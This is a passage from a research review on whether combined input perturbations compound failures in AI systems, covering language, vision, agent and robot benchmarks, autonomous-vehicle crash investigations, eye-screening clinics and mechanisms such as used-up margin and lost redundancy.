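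Each condition used a new sample of 56 problems, so each problem counts for 1.8 points and a harder sample can be mistaken for an interaction. Command R+'s excess of about 20 points is roughly two standard errors, which is not unusual for the largest of 13 results. Each model also wrote its own background detail, and a weak model could have changed the problem in the process.

*AutoEvoEval* (2025) applied two changes in sequence to questions with fixed answers, for example adding irrelevant answer options and then shuffling the options. It reports that the two changes together often reduced performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. This suggests stronger compounding than Liu and colleagues found, although the kinds of change were different.

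### Patients who are hard to interview

In a conversation, a model can try to recover missing information by asking for it. In *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played doctors and questioned a simulated patient in 85 cases. On average, they diagnosed 78.8% of cases correctly when the patient cooperated, 68.9% when the patient withheld facts, 70.6% when the patient tried to dominate the conversation, and 81.2% when the patient spoke incoherently.

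These behaviours did not compound when combined. Withholding with incoherent speech scored 69.2%, close to the 71.0% that independence predicts. Withholding with a domineering manner scored 67.3%, above the predicted 61.8% and barely below withholding alone. In the pairs without invented symptoms, models still misdiagnosed 11% to 16% of the cases they had diagnosed correctly both with a cooperative patient and under each behaviour alone. As with the robot policies, ordinary variation between runs could produce some of these reversals.

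The pairs that did compound all involved a patient who invented or distorted symptoms. Models scored 37% to 41% on these pairs, compared with the 49% to 58% expected if the two problems acted independently. These pairs fall outside the usual definition of a perturbation, because false symptoms change the evidence for the diagnosis. In one case, a patient had brief vertigo caused by moving the head. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only withheld facts or only gave a false account. When the patient did both, four of them diagnosed a temporary blockage of blood flow to the brain, because the patient hid the facts that would have corrected the false account.

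### Changes to an image and its question

In the tests described earlier, Wan and Wang found that two recent vision-language models failed at least one combination of image and text changes on more than a quarter of the questions they had passed under each change alone. The failures were concentrated on particular questions. Qwen2.5-VL failed 22% of these questions under two or more combinations, compared with about 5% if the failures had been scattered at random. The most harmful pair was blur with neighbouring-key typing errors, which caused Qwen2.5-VL to fail 4.0% and Qwen3-VL 2.4% of the questions they had answered correctly under both changes separately. Wan and Wang re-examined 71 combined failures and upheld 57 as genuine mistakes after settling disputes over synonyms, reference answers and format.

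A failure that appears only under a combination need not involve an interaction, and Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTest*, measured how often it does. They edited images with a generative network, reworded the text, and ran four versions of each input: the original, each change alone, and both. For models that reveal their probabilities, they calculated a margin $\eta$, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave under the combination. If the two effects simply add up, the margin under both should be

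$$\tilde{\eta} = \eta_{\text{image}} + \eta_{\text{text}} - \eta_{\text{original}}.$$

Suppose the original margin is 3 and each change removes 2. The model passes each single test with a margin of 1, but adding the two effects gives a predicted margin of −1, so it fails under both changes without any interaction. A combined failure counts as an interaction only if the predicted margin is still positive. By that test, 16.5% of the confirmed combined failures were interactions, and the other 83.5% resulted from the two separate effects adding up.

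Duan and colleagues also show that testers can easily overcount failures. An automated judge checked whether each altered input kept its expected answer and whether the model's output was wrong. It rejected 22.5% of the apparent combined failures, mostly because the combined input did not pass these checks. The search favoured pairs of changes that had not caused failures separately, so its success rate (91 to 197 confirmed failures per 1,000 combined tests in the main experiment) does not estimate how often users would see such failures.

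In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged the text, pictures and audio of 273 examples and tested each of four models on 29 combinations of damage. Only a handful of combinations produced lower scores than their most damaging component did alone, and none did for the two Gemini models. This is some evidence against compounding, but reviewers had removed pictures and recordings that people could no longer interpret, including 36% of the versions at the highest severity. The remaining examples were probably easier, which would raise some combined scores.

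Under heavy visual noise, all 14 models in a wider comparison did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may keep relying on text that looks mostly intact, but their scores can't confirm this. Deleting words can also remove information needed for the answer, so some of these combinations change the task.

### ToolRobustBench

*ToolRobustBench* tests agents on single tool calls. A user might ask for the metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre, "not just the time". The agent has to choose the route tool instead of the similar travel-time tool, fill in the start, destination and mode of transport, and report the result correctly. Programs with fixed outputs replace live services, so every task has a known answer.

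The benchmark has 14 kinds of perturbation in four families, which affect the tool's name or description, the user's request, the tool's output, and how the tool runs (for example, a timeout). Each kind has light, medium and heavy versions. The seven models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen Plus, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. They succeeded on 97.9% of tasks without perturbations. With one kind of perturbation at a time, the average success rate was 91.8% for altered tool names and descriptions, 77.3% for altered requests, 68.8% for problems running the tool, and 45.5% for altered tool output.

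The main combined tests used five pairs at medium and heavy severity:

- vaguer tool descriptions, and distracting details in the request
- tools that are easy to confuse, and competing answers in the output
- renamed tools, and an unavailable service
- conflicting instructions in the request, and competing answers in the output
- missing details in the request, and inconsistent results from repeated attempts to run the tool

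Each model attempted 16 tasks for each pair at each severity. The table averages success over the five pairs and seven models. The stronger member's score follows from the published averages. The independence prediction is rough because it multiplies averages instead of treating each pair separately.

| Severity | Weaker member alone | Stronger member alone | Independence prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
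| Medium | 62.1% | 88.7% | 56% | 44.8% |
| Heavy | 29.2% | 72.2% | 22% | 20.0% |

*ToolRobustBench* concludes that the weaker member's score does not predict the combined score, and the averages support this at both severities. At medium severity, the pairs also scored about 11 points below what two independent problems would produce, which suggests real compounding. At heavy severity, they scored within about 2 points of that level, so independent effects would account for most of the 9-point gap below the weaker member. However, scores this low also leave little room for a larger shortfall.

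#### The most harmful pairs

Performance fell furthest below that of the weaker member in the two pairs with competing answers in the tool's output. In one pair, the agent first had to choose between similar tools, and in the other it had to interpret a contradictory request. When only the request or only the tool descriptions were altered, about 90% of failures came from choosing the wrong tool. In these two pairs, a larger share of failures came from incorrect arguments, the main error when only the output was altered. In the metro example, an agent unsure whether the user wants a route or a travel time could receive a reply containing a 22-minute metro journey and another journey, and report the wrong one.

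A contradictory request can be unfair even if the benchmark's designers have one answer in mind, and it is more likely to be unfair when the output contains a second plausible answer. The human check of whether answers were still recoverable covered missing output data, which is not in any of the five pairs. A reviewer could recover at least part of the answer in all 20 light cases, 14 of 20 medium cases and 7 of 20 heavy cases. A similar check of the two most harmful pairs would show how much of the shortfall on those pairs is due to the models.

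#### Combinations that scored higher than a member

Scores were higher under two pairs of perturbations than under the lower-scoring perturbation in each pair alone. The difference was 11.4 points for vaguer descriptions with distracting details at heavy severity, and 7.7 points for missing details with inconsistent runs at medium severity. *ToolRobustBench* suggests that these higher scores may reflect floor effects, clearer signs of failure, or differences between the test items used for pairs and for single perturbations, rather than gains in robustness.

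Clearer feedback could plausibly explain the second pair, because an obvious error message can be easier to interpret than a puzzling partial result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, succeeded on 43.1% of medium runtime problems and 55.6% of heavy ones. This explanation doesn't fit the first pair, which has no runtime problem. A floor effect can stop a score from falling further but can't raise it by 11 points. Different test items or chance are more likely explanations. With 112 combined runs for each pair and severity, the margin of error could be about 11 points, and more if the same few tasks were hard for every model.

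#### How the choice of pairs affects the result

The five pairs are a small share of the 73 possible pairs that combine perturbations from different families. *ToolRobustBench* left out incompatible mixtures and those on which success approached zero, which can hide the worst failures. The selection may also be milder than a random one, because only two of the five pairs include altered output, the hardest family, compared with 40 of the 73 possible pairs. The averages show that compounding happens in some pairs, but not how common it is.

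The severity levels also make single and combined perturbations harder to compare, because many "single" heavy perturbations already combine several changes of the same kind.

### Longer agent tasks

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison on multi-step work, changes one thing at a time. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, and removed, added or falsified information in one of four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Average success fell from 70.3% to 55.0% on APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks, and from 25.0% to 18.4% on Toolathlon, which uses everyday software. Missing information in the request did by far the most harm on Toolathlon. In a case study of one model, rewriting a tool's description lowered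 success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, probably because a wrong description produces no error message.

The same design could test combinations of changes. Pairing changes in different places would give 54 pairs, or 1,350 runs per model on each benchmark, compared with 300 for the single changes. We cannot tell from the single-change scores whether an agent that copes with an incomplete request and a wrong tool description separately would cope with both in one task. Similarly, none of the text and image experiments combines a long document with a second language, or a poor scan with an unusual page layout.

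## Have combined conditions caused failures in the field?

AI systems have failed in the field under several difficult conditions at once, but none of the investigations and studies below shows that a failure required all of them. In the best-known case, the 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, one condition is probably enough to explain why the car didn't brake.

An accident resembles a single run of a combined test. If a car hits a pedestrian in rain, at night and with a dirty lens, investigators know the result for all three conditions together (111, in the notation used earlier). To show that the failure needed all three, they have to repeat the scene with each condition removed in turn (011, 101 and 110) and find that the car stops every time. These counterfactual tests need care when two of the conditions would each have caused the failure alone, because removing just one of them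 then doesn't prevent the failure.

| Case | Conditions present | Conditions that someone varied |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Truck crossing the road, clear afternoon, inattentive driver | Direction of the other vehicle |
| Tempe, 2018 | Night, pedestrian pushing a bicycle away from a crossing, distracted operator | None (only the software) |
| Nine Tesla crashes under investigation in 2026 | Reduced visibility, such as glare, fog or dust | None in the published documents |
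| Thai eye clinics, 2018–19 | Bright rooms, poor photographs, slow connections | None |

Two US agencies investigated the road cases. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety.

### A crossing truck near Williston

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a Florida highway into the path of a Tesla Model S. The car was running on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's full attention. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and the driver died. Tesla initially said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky.

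The official investigations give little support to the idea that the sky contributed to the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness said glare was not a problem. Investigators recovered some images from the car's camera, but none from the crash, so they couldn't check how the trailer had appeared in its images. NTSB concluded that the system was not designed to identify a truck crossing the car's path and did not identify this one.

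NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains the limitation. The camera software was trained to recognise vehicles from many images of their rear ends, and the radar was designed for vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. Neither was well suited to detecting a trailer crossing the road, whatever its colour. Automatic braking also required both sensors to agree, so a failure of either one prevented it.

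Shortly after the crash, NHTSA ran track tests with a similar Model S and a Mercedes. Both cars avoided most collisions with a target ahead of them in the same lane, whether it was stopped, moving or slowing down. Neither responded effectively to an artificial vehicle that crossed or turned across their path. Of all the cases here, this comes closest to a counterfactual test, because it changes one condition, the other vehicle's direction, from its normal value. The published results don't include tests of different colours or skies, so a pale trailer and a bright background could still have made detection harder. But a darker trailer or a cloudy day would probably not have made the car brake.

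A later crash also suggests that this kind of accident can happen without a bright afternoon sky. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a fatal intersection collision in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, before sunrise. The car was a newer model on a different road, so the two crashes are not a controlled comparison.

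The Williston crash had more than one cause, but the best evidence for a combination concerns the two drivers. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other, which investigators judged enough for either one to prevent the crash.

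### A pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry road with street lighting, at a point with no marked crossing.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, even though it was dark. Its sensors included radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark.

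Uber's self-driving software failed to identify the pedestrian correctly or predict her path in time. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how it switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never settled on a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her earlier movements when predicting her path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, citing the investigators' documents, reported that the design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. The software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her.

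The bicycle and the place where the pedestrian crossed may have done more harm together than either alone. Without the bicycle, the software might have labelled her consistently and tracked her movement across the road. At a marked crossing, it might have expected a pedestrian to cross. Nobody has published a test of either possibility. A simulation could run the vehicle's approach in eight versions, with and without the bicycle, at and away from a crossing, and by day and by night.

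The NTSB describes two simulations that changed the software but kept the conditions. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version of its system, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, early enough to brake. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off for when its computer was driving. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Like the reference solvers described earlier, these systems show that the situation was manageable, but not which conditions were necessary for the original software to fail.

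As in Williston, investigators attributed the crash mainly to people. The NTSB found that the operator was looking at her phone when she should have been watching the road. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety procedures. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the pedestrian's impairment and her choice of crossing place also contributed.

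### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The most relevant current case is an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system. FSD uses only cameras to monitor the road, and the driver has to supervise it. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

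NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including one death and one injury, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. It mainly concerns the part of Tesla's FSD that should detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes investigators reviewed, this part did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

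Tesla began developing an update to this warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. It later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. Like the Uber replay, this is a claim about what different software might have done, but it is weaker because "affected" doesn't mean "prevented".

The published summaries mention glare and airborne obscurants (such as fog or dust) but don't list the conditions in each crash, so a reader can't tell how many of the nine involved two conditions at once. The investigation may not reveal this either. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA listed each condition separately and did not ask about combinations such as glare in fog.

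The same letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. It gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions that a vehicle may be able to clear with wipers and headlights. That is reasonable for each condition alone, but clearing one can make another worse. Headlights help on a clear night, but in fog some of their light scatters back towards the camera. Lowering a camera's exposure reduces glare from a low sun, but also darkens a pedestrian standing in shadow.

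A warning system that checks each condition against its own limit could also miss combinations. Suppose it warns the driver when either glare or dust reaches 60 on a scale of 100. Glare and dust at 50 each would trigger no warning, even if together they hid the car in front. Tesla hasn't published enough about its system to show whether it works this way, and NHTSA has asked for a description of the software logic.

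Crash counts alone can't show an interaction either. Let $n_{11}$ be the number of crashes with both glare and dust, and $m_{11}$ the number of miles driven with both, with 10, 01 and 00 for glare alone, dust alone and neither. If $r = n/m$ is the crash rate per mile, the interaction on the multiplicative scale is

$$\frac{r_{11}\,r_{00}}{r_{10}\,r_{01}} = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00}}{n_{10}\,n_{01}} \times \frac{m_{10}\,m_{01}}{m_{11}\,m_{00}}.$$

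A value above 1 means the two conditions together multiply the crash rate by more than the product of their separate effects. The last fraction accounts for how often the conditions occur together. Without it, many crashes in dusty glare could mean only that people often drive in dusty glare. The investigation covers only crashes in reduced visibility, which leaves out $n_{00}$. NHTSA asked for mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. Even with all these figures, nine crashes would be far too few for a useful estimate.

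Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them, including the details of each crash, to 23 September. By early December, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Outside driving, a well-documented case is a Google system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed nurses using it in 11 clinics in Thailand (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020).

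A good photograph of the retina needs a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that they could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) for not meeting its quality standard. Patients with rejected images got no diagnosis rather than a possibly wrong one, but they could then face a trip to a specialist. Nurses also complained that the system rejected some blurred images that they could read themselves.

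The system ran on remote computers, so clinics had to upload each photograph. A result took a few seconds on a good internet connection, but some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One clinic lost its connection for two hours and screened 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

Beede and colleagues did not compare rejection rates in bright and dark rooms on the same patients, or separate the effects of lighting from those of the connection. A slow connection doesn't make a photograph worse, but it does make each rejection more costly. Suppose a nurse retakes every rejected photograph until the system accepts one. If each upload takes $t$ seconds and the system rejects a share $p$ of photographs, the average upload time per accepted photograph is $t/(1-p)$:

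| | 5% rejected | 21% rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5-second upload | 5.3 seconds | 6.3 seconds |
| 90-second upload | 94.7 seconds | 113.9 seconds |

Adding the two separate delays predicts about 96 seconds with both problems, 18 seconds less than the actual figure. There is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. The extra delay comes entirely from how the clinic uses the system, so testing the image classifier alone would not reveal it. The 5% and 5-second figures are invented for illustration. A nurse with a queue of patients would probably give up after one or two attempts.

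### The operational design domain

Safety engineers call the conditions in which an automated system is meant to work its *operational design domain*. According to the NTSB, these can include road type, location, road markings, weather, speed and lighting. Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, only on highways with entry and exit ramps. The Williston road had ordinary intersections, but the software let the driver use Autopilot there. The NTSB therefore recommended that manufacturers add safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

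A design domain describes where a system should work. If it allows night driving, rain and speeds up to 70 mph without further limits, it also allows all three together, though it doesn't by itself require any particular test. Public claims can be broader. NHTSA asked Tesla whether its chief executive, Elon Musk, was accurate when he posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions."

Setting a separate limit for each condition can be unsafe even when each limit is sensible. Suppose a car can detect an obstacle 160 metres away by day and 120 metres away at night, and takes one second to react. At 70 mph, it needs about 101 metres to stop on a dry road, braking at 7 m/s², and about 140 metres on a wet road, braking at 4.5 m/s². It can stop in time on a dry night or a wet day, but not on a wet night. Lowering the limit to 60 mph on wet nights would reduce the stopping distance to about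 107 metres. A manufacturer can write this joint limit into the design domain only if it has considered the combination.

### Triggering conditions in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Under the standard, manufacturers look for weaknesses in a system's design or performance and for *triggering conditions*, the features of a driving situation that turn those weaknesses into dangerous behaviour. The Williston crash is a clear example of such a hazard. NHTSA found no defect in the car's braking or Autopilot systems, which had performed as designed. The weakness was poor detection of crossing traffic, and the truck's turn was the triggering condition.

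The standard's definitions allow for more than one triggering condition to activate the same weakness, so combinations are within its scope. But it doesn't set a minimum order of combination or require t-way coverage. Manufacturers choose their test cases and must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A tester could list low sun and dust as two triggering conditions, test each alone, and never test low sun shining through dust. Testers could cover such combinations more systematically with covering arrays or the search methods described earlier.

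Under the standard, manufacturers should also look for unforeseen dangerous situations, for example by driving on public roads. Such driving can reveal unexpected combinations, but finding rare ones takes many miles. If a combination occurs on average once in 10 million miles, independently of earlier occurrences, there is a 74% chance that it won't occur during a 3-million-mile test. If it does occur, it will probably occur only once, which isn't enough to show whether the system handles it reliably.

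## Why do some combinations compound while others do not?

At least five mechanisms can make a combination do more harm than its parts predict. One distortion can use up the safety margin that would have absorbed the other, or the two can remove different copies of the same information. The order of the distortions can matter, the system may never have trained on the combination, and an error at one stage of a pipeline can make the next stage harder. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and researchers have seldom tested them against each other.

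### Used-up margin

An input's margin is its distance from the point where the system's output becomes wrong. Suppose the margins in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and an input fails when its margin falls below zero. Distortion A lowers every margin by 0.8, B lowers every margin by 0.9, and the reductions add. The success rate is 97.7% on clean inputs, 88.5% under A, 86.4% under B and 61.8% under both. If A and B caused failures independently, the rate under both would be 78%. The gap looks like a harmful interaction, although A lowers each margin by the same amount whether or not B is present. It arises because about a quarter of the inputs have margins between 0.9 and 1.7, so they survive either distortion alone but fail under both.

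The size of the shortfall depends on severity:

| Damage from A and B | A alone | B alone | Both | Independence prediction | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.45 | 94.5% | 93.9% | 87.5% | 90.9% | 3 points |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 88.5% | 86.4% | 61.8% | 78.3% | 16 points |
| 1.6 and 1.8 | 65.5% | 57.9% | 8.1% | 38.8% | 31 points |
| 3.2 and 3.6 | 11.5% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | under 1 point |

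Milder distortions should therefore compound less. Extreme ones should too, because they leave little success to lose. Two earlier results fit this pattern. VLA-JEPA's net effect went from −1 point at the mildest level to −11 at the middle one, and the tool-using agents' shortfall shrank from about 11 points at medium severity to 2 at heavy severity.

Duan and colleagues provide the best direct evidence that used-up margin causes compounding. In the vision-language models they tested, adding the two changes in margin was enough to explain 83.5% of the confirmed combined failures. Used-up margin is therefore a demonstrated cause of compounding in those models, but it remains a conjecture for robots because nobody has measured their margins in the combined tests.

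The simple version of the model also predicts too much harm for robots. From the single-factor scores that Fei and colleagues measured for OpenVLA-OFT, it predicts success rates between 2% and 54% for their 15 pairs. The policy did 11 to 24 percentage points better on every pair, though still worse than independence predicts. A likely reason is that real perturbations don't harm every case by the same amount. If each one made some cases fail at random and had no effect on the rest, independence would hold exactly. The observed scores lie between the two predictions, as they would if a camera shift made some runs fail and only slightly weakened others.

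#### Damages that don't add

The damage that two changes do to the margin doesn't always add, even when the changes are as simple as a shift and a rotation. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, trace one reason to the way software moves an image. When a pixel moves by a fraction of its width, the software fills it with a weighted average of its neighbours, which blurs the image slightly whichever way the pixel moves. Suppose a rotation moves a pixel 0.3 to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 to the left. Together they leave it in place with no blur, but a tester who adds their separate effects counts two blurs. In general, the blur along one direction depends on $|a+b|$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two movements, while the sum of the separate effects depends on $|a|+|b|$.

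Bounja and Sakat used the slopes of a classifier's margin near each clean image to predict when the classifier's answer would change. On 16,384 transformed versions of 256 photographs, adding the separate effects of the transformations gave the wrong prediction 11.97% of the time. Including the interaction between them reduced this to 10.23%, which suggests the interaction is real. Most of the errors remained, probably because a network's margin curves away from its initial slope as the change gets larger.

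They also found nine sets of transformations whose margins changed sign in a pattern that no sum of separate effects can produce. For a simple example, suppose a classifier is right when an image moves right and turns clockwise, and when it moves left and turns anticlockwise, but wrong for the other two pairings. If the effects added, the margins for the two correct pairings would have the same total as the margins for the two incorrect ones. The totals can't be equal, because margins are positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

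### Lost redundancy

Many inputs contain the same information in more than one form, and a system often needs only one of them. Suppose an object's colour and its shape are each enough to identify it. One distortion destroys the colour in 30% of images, and another independently destroys the shape in 40%. The system scores 100% under either distortion alone, so if their effects on accuracy were independent, it would also score 100% under both together. It scores 88% instead, because 12% of the images lose both cues.

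Fei and colleagues tested this kind of backup in robots with one external camera and one on the wrist. When they replaced the external view with black frames, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. When both views were black, almost no runs succeeded. The policies can evidently often succeed with the wrist camera alone, but the test doesn't measure an interaction, because it has no condition with only the wrist view black. A robot with no images would probably fail anyway.

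Their main results include a more informative comparison, between OpenVLA-OFT in its usual form and a version trained without the wrist camera. The fourth column gives the independence baseline's predictions when the loss of that camera and each perturbation are treated as two factors.

| Perturbation | With wrist camera | Without it | Independence prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | | |
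| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 58.6% | −41.8 |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 51.4% | 75.3% | −23.9 |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 68.2% | 84.2% | −16.0 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5% | 73.2% | 80.0% | −6.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 72.3% | 75.7% | −3.4 |
| Background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 90.7% | +1.8 |
| Starting pose | 37.2% | 43.7% | 36.5% | +7.2 |

Removing the wrist camera costs less than 2 points in normal conditions, so a single-factor test would suggest that the camera hardly matters. But without it, changing the outside camera's viewpoint severely reduces performance. The three largest shortfalls are for perturbations that directly degrade the outside camera's picture, as expected if the wrist camera had been serving as a backup. Differences in training between the versions with and without the wrist camera could explain part of the gap, and probably explain why the version without it copes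 better with a new starting pose. Even so, this is strong evidence that losing a backup can make a later distortion much more harmful.

Speech has a similar backup, because a recogniser can use a video of the speaker's lips when the sound is noisy. *Watch or Listen* (2023) tests recognisers with both streams corrupted, either alternately or simultaneously. Alternating corruption always leaves one good stream, so only simultaneous corruption removes the backup. *Multi-Task Corrupted Prediction for Learning Robust Audio-Visual Speech Representation* (2025) presents a training method for when both streams are corrupted. Losing a backup could also explain why the violence detector described earlier fell below all four baselines when both picture and sound were corrupted, but nobody has tested that explanation.

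### Order of application

Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 20 is added independently to each pixel of an evenly grey image. A blur then replaces each pixel with the average of a nine-pixel block. Averaging nine independent values divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{9}$, so the noise falls to about 6.7. If the blur comes first, the noise stays at 20. In a photograph, the blur would remove the same detail either way, but blurring first would leave three times as much noise.

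Darkening behaves similarly. Reducing a noisy image to a quarter of its brightness turns a pixel with brightness 100 and noise of 20 into one with brightness 25 and noise of 5, so the signal is still five times the noise. If the image is darkened before the noise is added, the pixel has brightness 25 and noise of 20, and the signal is only 1.25 times the noise.

The order in which two perturbations are applied can create an apparent interaction. Every baseline uses only the clean score and the single-factor scores, which are the same for both orders. If the two orders give different success rates, no baseline can match both.

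For some pairs, such as inverting an image's colours and rotating it by 90 degrees, the order makes no difference. For others, each order represents a different situation. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* gives the example of blurring and shrinking an image. Blurring first represents a distant object with damaged edges, while shrinking first represents a sharp distant object seen by someone with poor eyesight.

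Testers can avoid an arbitrary choice by simulating the device that produces the image. *Dirty Pixels* (2017) simulated a phone camera with several amounts of lens blur and light levels from moonlight to indoor lighting. In the darkest light and with the blur at the edge of the lens, the Inception-v4 classifier scored almost 60% lower than on the original photographs.

Researchers who repair damaged images also have to consider order. *DiTTo* (2026), a restoration system, treats the same distortions applied in a different order as a different case. The order of repairs can matter too, though sometimes only slightly. For dark, noisy images, *An Intelligent Agentic System for Complex Image Restoration Problems* (2024) reports a failure rate of 32% when noise was removed first and 35% when the image was brightened first.

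The order in which perturbations are applied changes the image, as a matter of arithmetic. Most published tests use only one order, so it is unknown how much of the compounding they find comes from the order.

### Combinations missing from training

A system can learn to handle each distortion separately and still fail when they are combined, as the networks trained by Mason and colleagues did. The reason is less certain. A network could learn to recognise foggy signs by their pale outlines and night-time signs by their bright reflections, but neither cue would help much on a foggy night. The neuron measurements by Mason and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, but they only show correlations, so a neuron's familiar response to a combination could be either a cause or a result of correct recognition.

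Training on combinations brought Hsiung and colleagues' classifier close to the independence prediction. It may also explain why Xie and colleagues' robot policies handled most pairs well. But such training might increase the system's margins in general without teaching it anything specific to combinations.

### Errors passed between stages

In a pipeline, such as an agent that chooses a tool, fills in its arguments and reads the reply, an early mistake can cause a later one without producing an interaction. If every early mistake makes the whole task fail and the later stage is otherwise unaffected, the overall success rate is the product of the stages' success rates, as independence predicts.

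Perturbations interact when the agent normally catches some of its early mistakes at a later stage. Suppose an agent always succeeds on clean tasks. A confusing request makes it choose the wrong tool 20% of the time, but it notices half of these mistakes from the tool's reply and corrects them, so it succeeds 90% of the time. A garbled reply lowers success to 80% when the tool is right, and also prevents the agent from noticing a wrong tool. If the two effects were independent, the agent would succeed $0.9 \times 0.8$, or 72%, of the time when facing both problems, but its actual success rate is $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64%.

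*ToolRobustBench* provides good evidence that errors spread in this way. It traces each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong. The visible error differed from its source in 35.2% of failures caused by altered tool names or descriptions, and in 63.8% of those caused by problems running the tool. Correcting the source would have fixed 23 of 28 failures that had spread from one stage, but none of 22 failures with several independent faults. These tests used one kind of perturbation at a time, so the link to compounding is an inference.

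### Why some combinations do no extra harm

#### One factor dominates

When one perturbation makes nearly every case fail, a second one can add few failures. In tests by Sawada and Kasahara, the UniVLA policy succeeded in 3.8% of runs under the strongest camera change and 88.8% under the strongest lighting change. Adding the lighting change to the camera change could lower the success rate by at most 3.8 percentage points.

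Sometimes either perturbation alone is enough to cause failure. In *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied how much removing a visual problem lowers a robot's risk of failure. They tested six problems and all 15 pairs, with 100 runs for each condition. When the OpenVLA policy faced both changed lighting and a changed viewpoint, removing one problem cut the estimated risk by only 0.04 or 0.19, depending on which, while removing both cut it by 0.86.

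The two problems do less harm together than their separate effects suggest. The estimates imply that one problem alone raises the risk by 0.82 and the other by 0.67, but together they raise it by 0.86, much less than the sum of 1.49. This can look like strong compounding because fixing both problems lowers the risk by 0.86, while fixing only one lowers it by 0.04 or 0.19. Someone who fixes only one problem will therefore see little benefit. The estimates for the π0.5 policy were closer to additive.

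#### Both damage the same cases

Different perturbations often cause failures on the same hard cases, as they did for five of the policies that Sawada and Kasahara tested. If only those cases fail under the combination, the combined harm is less than it would be if the perturbations caused failures independently.

However, two conditions can still compound when their failures in single-factor tests overlap. In the margin example, every input that fails under A also fails under B, yet the pair causes far more failures than either condition alone. The result depends on how much margin is left in the inputs that pass both single-factor tests.

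#### One distortion hides or repairs another

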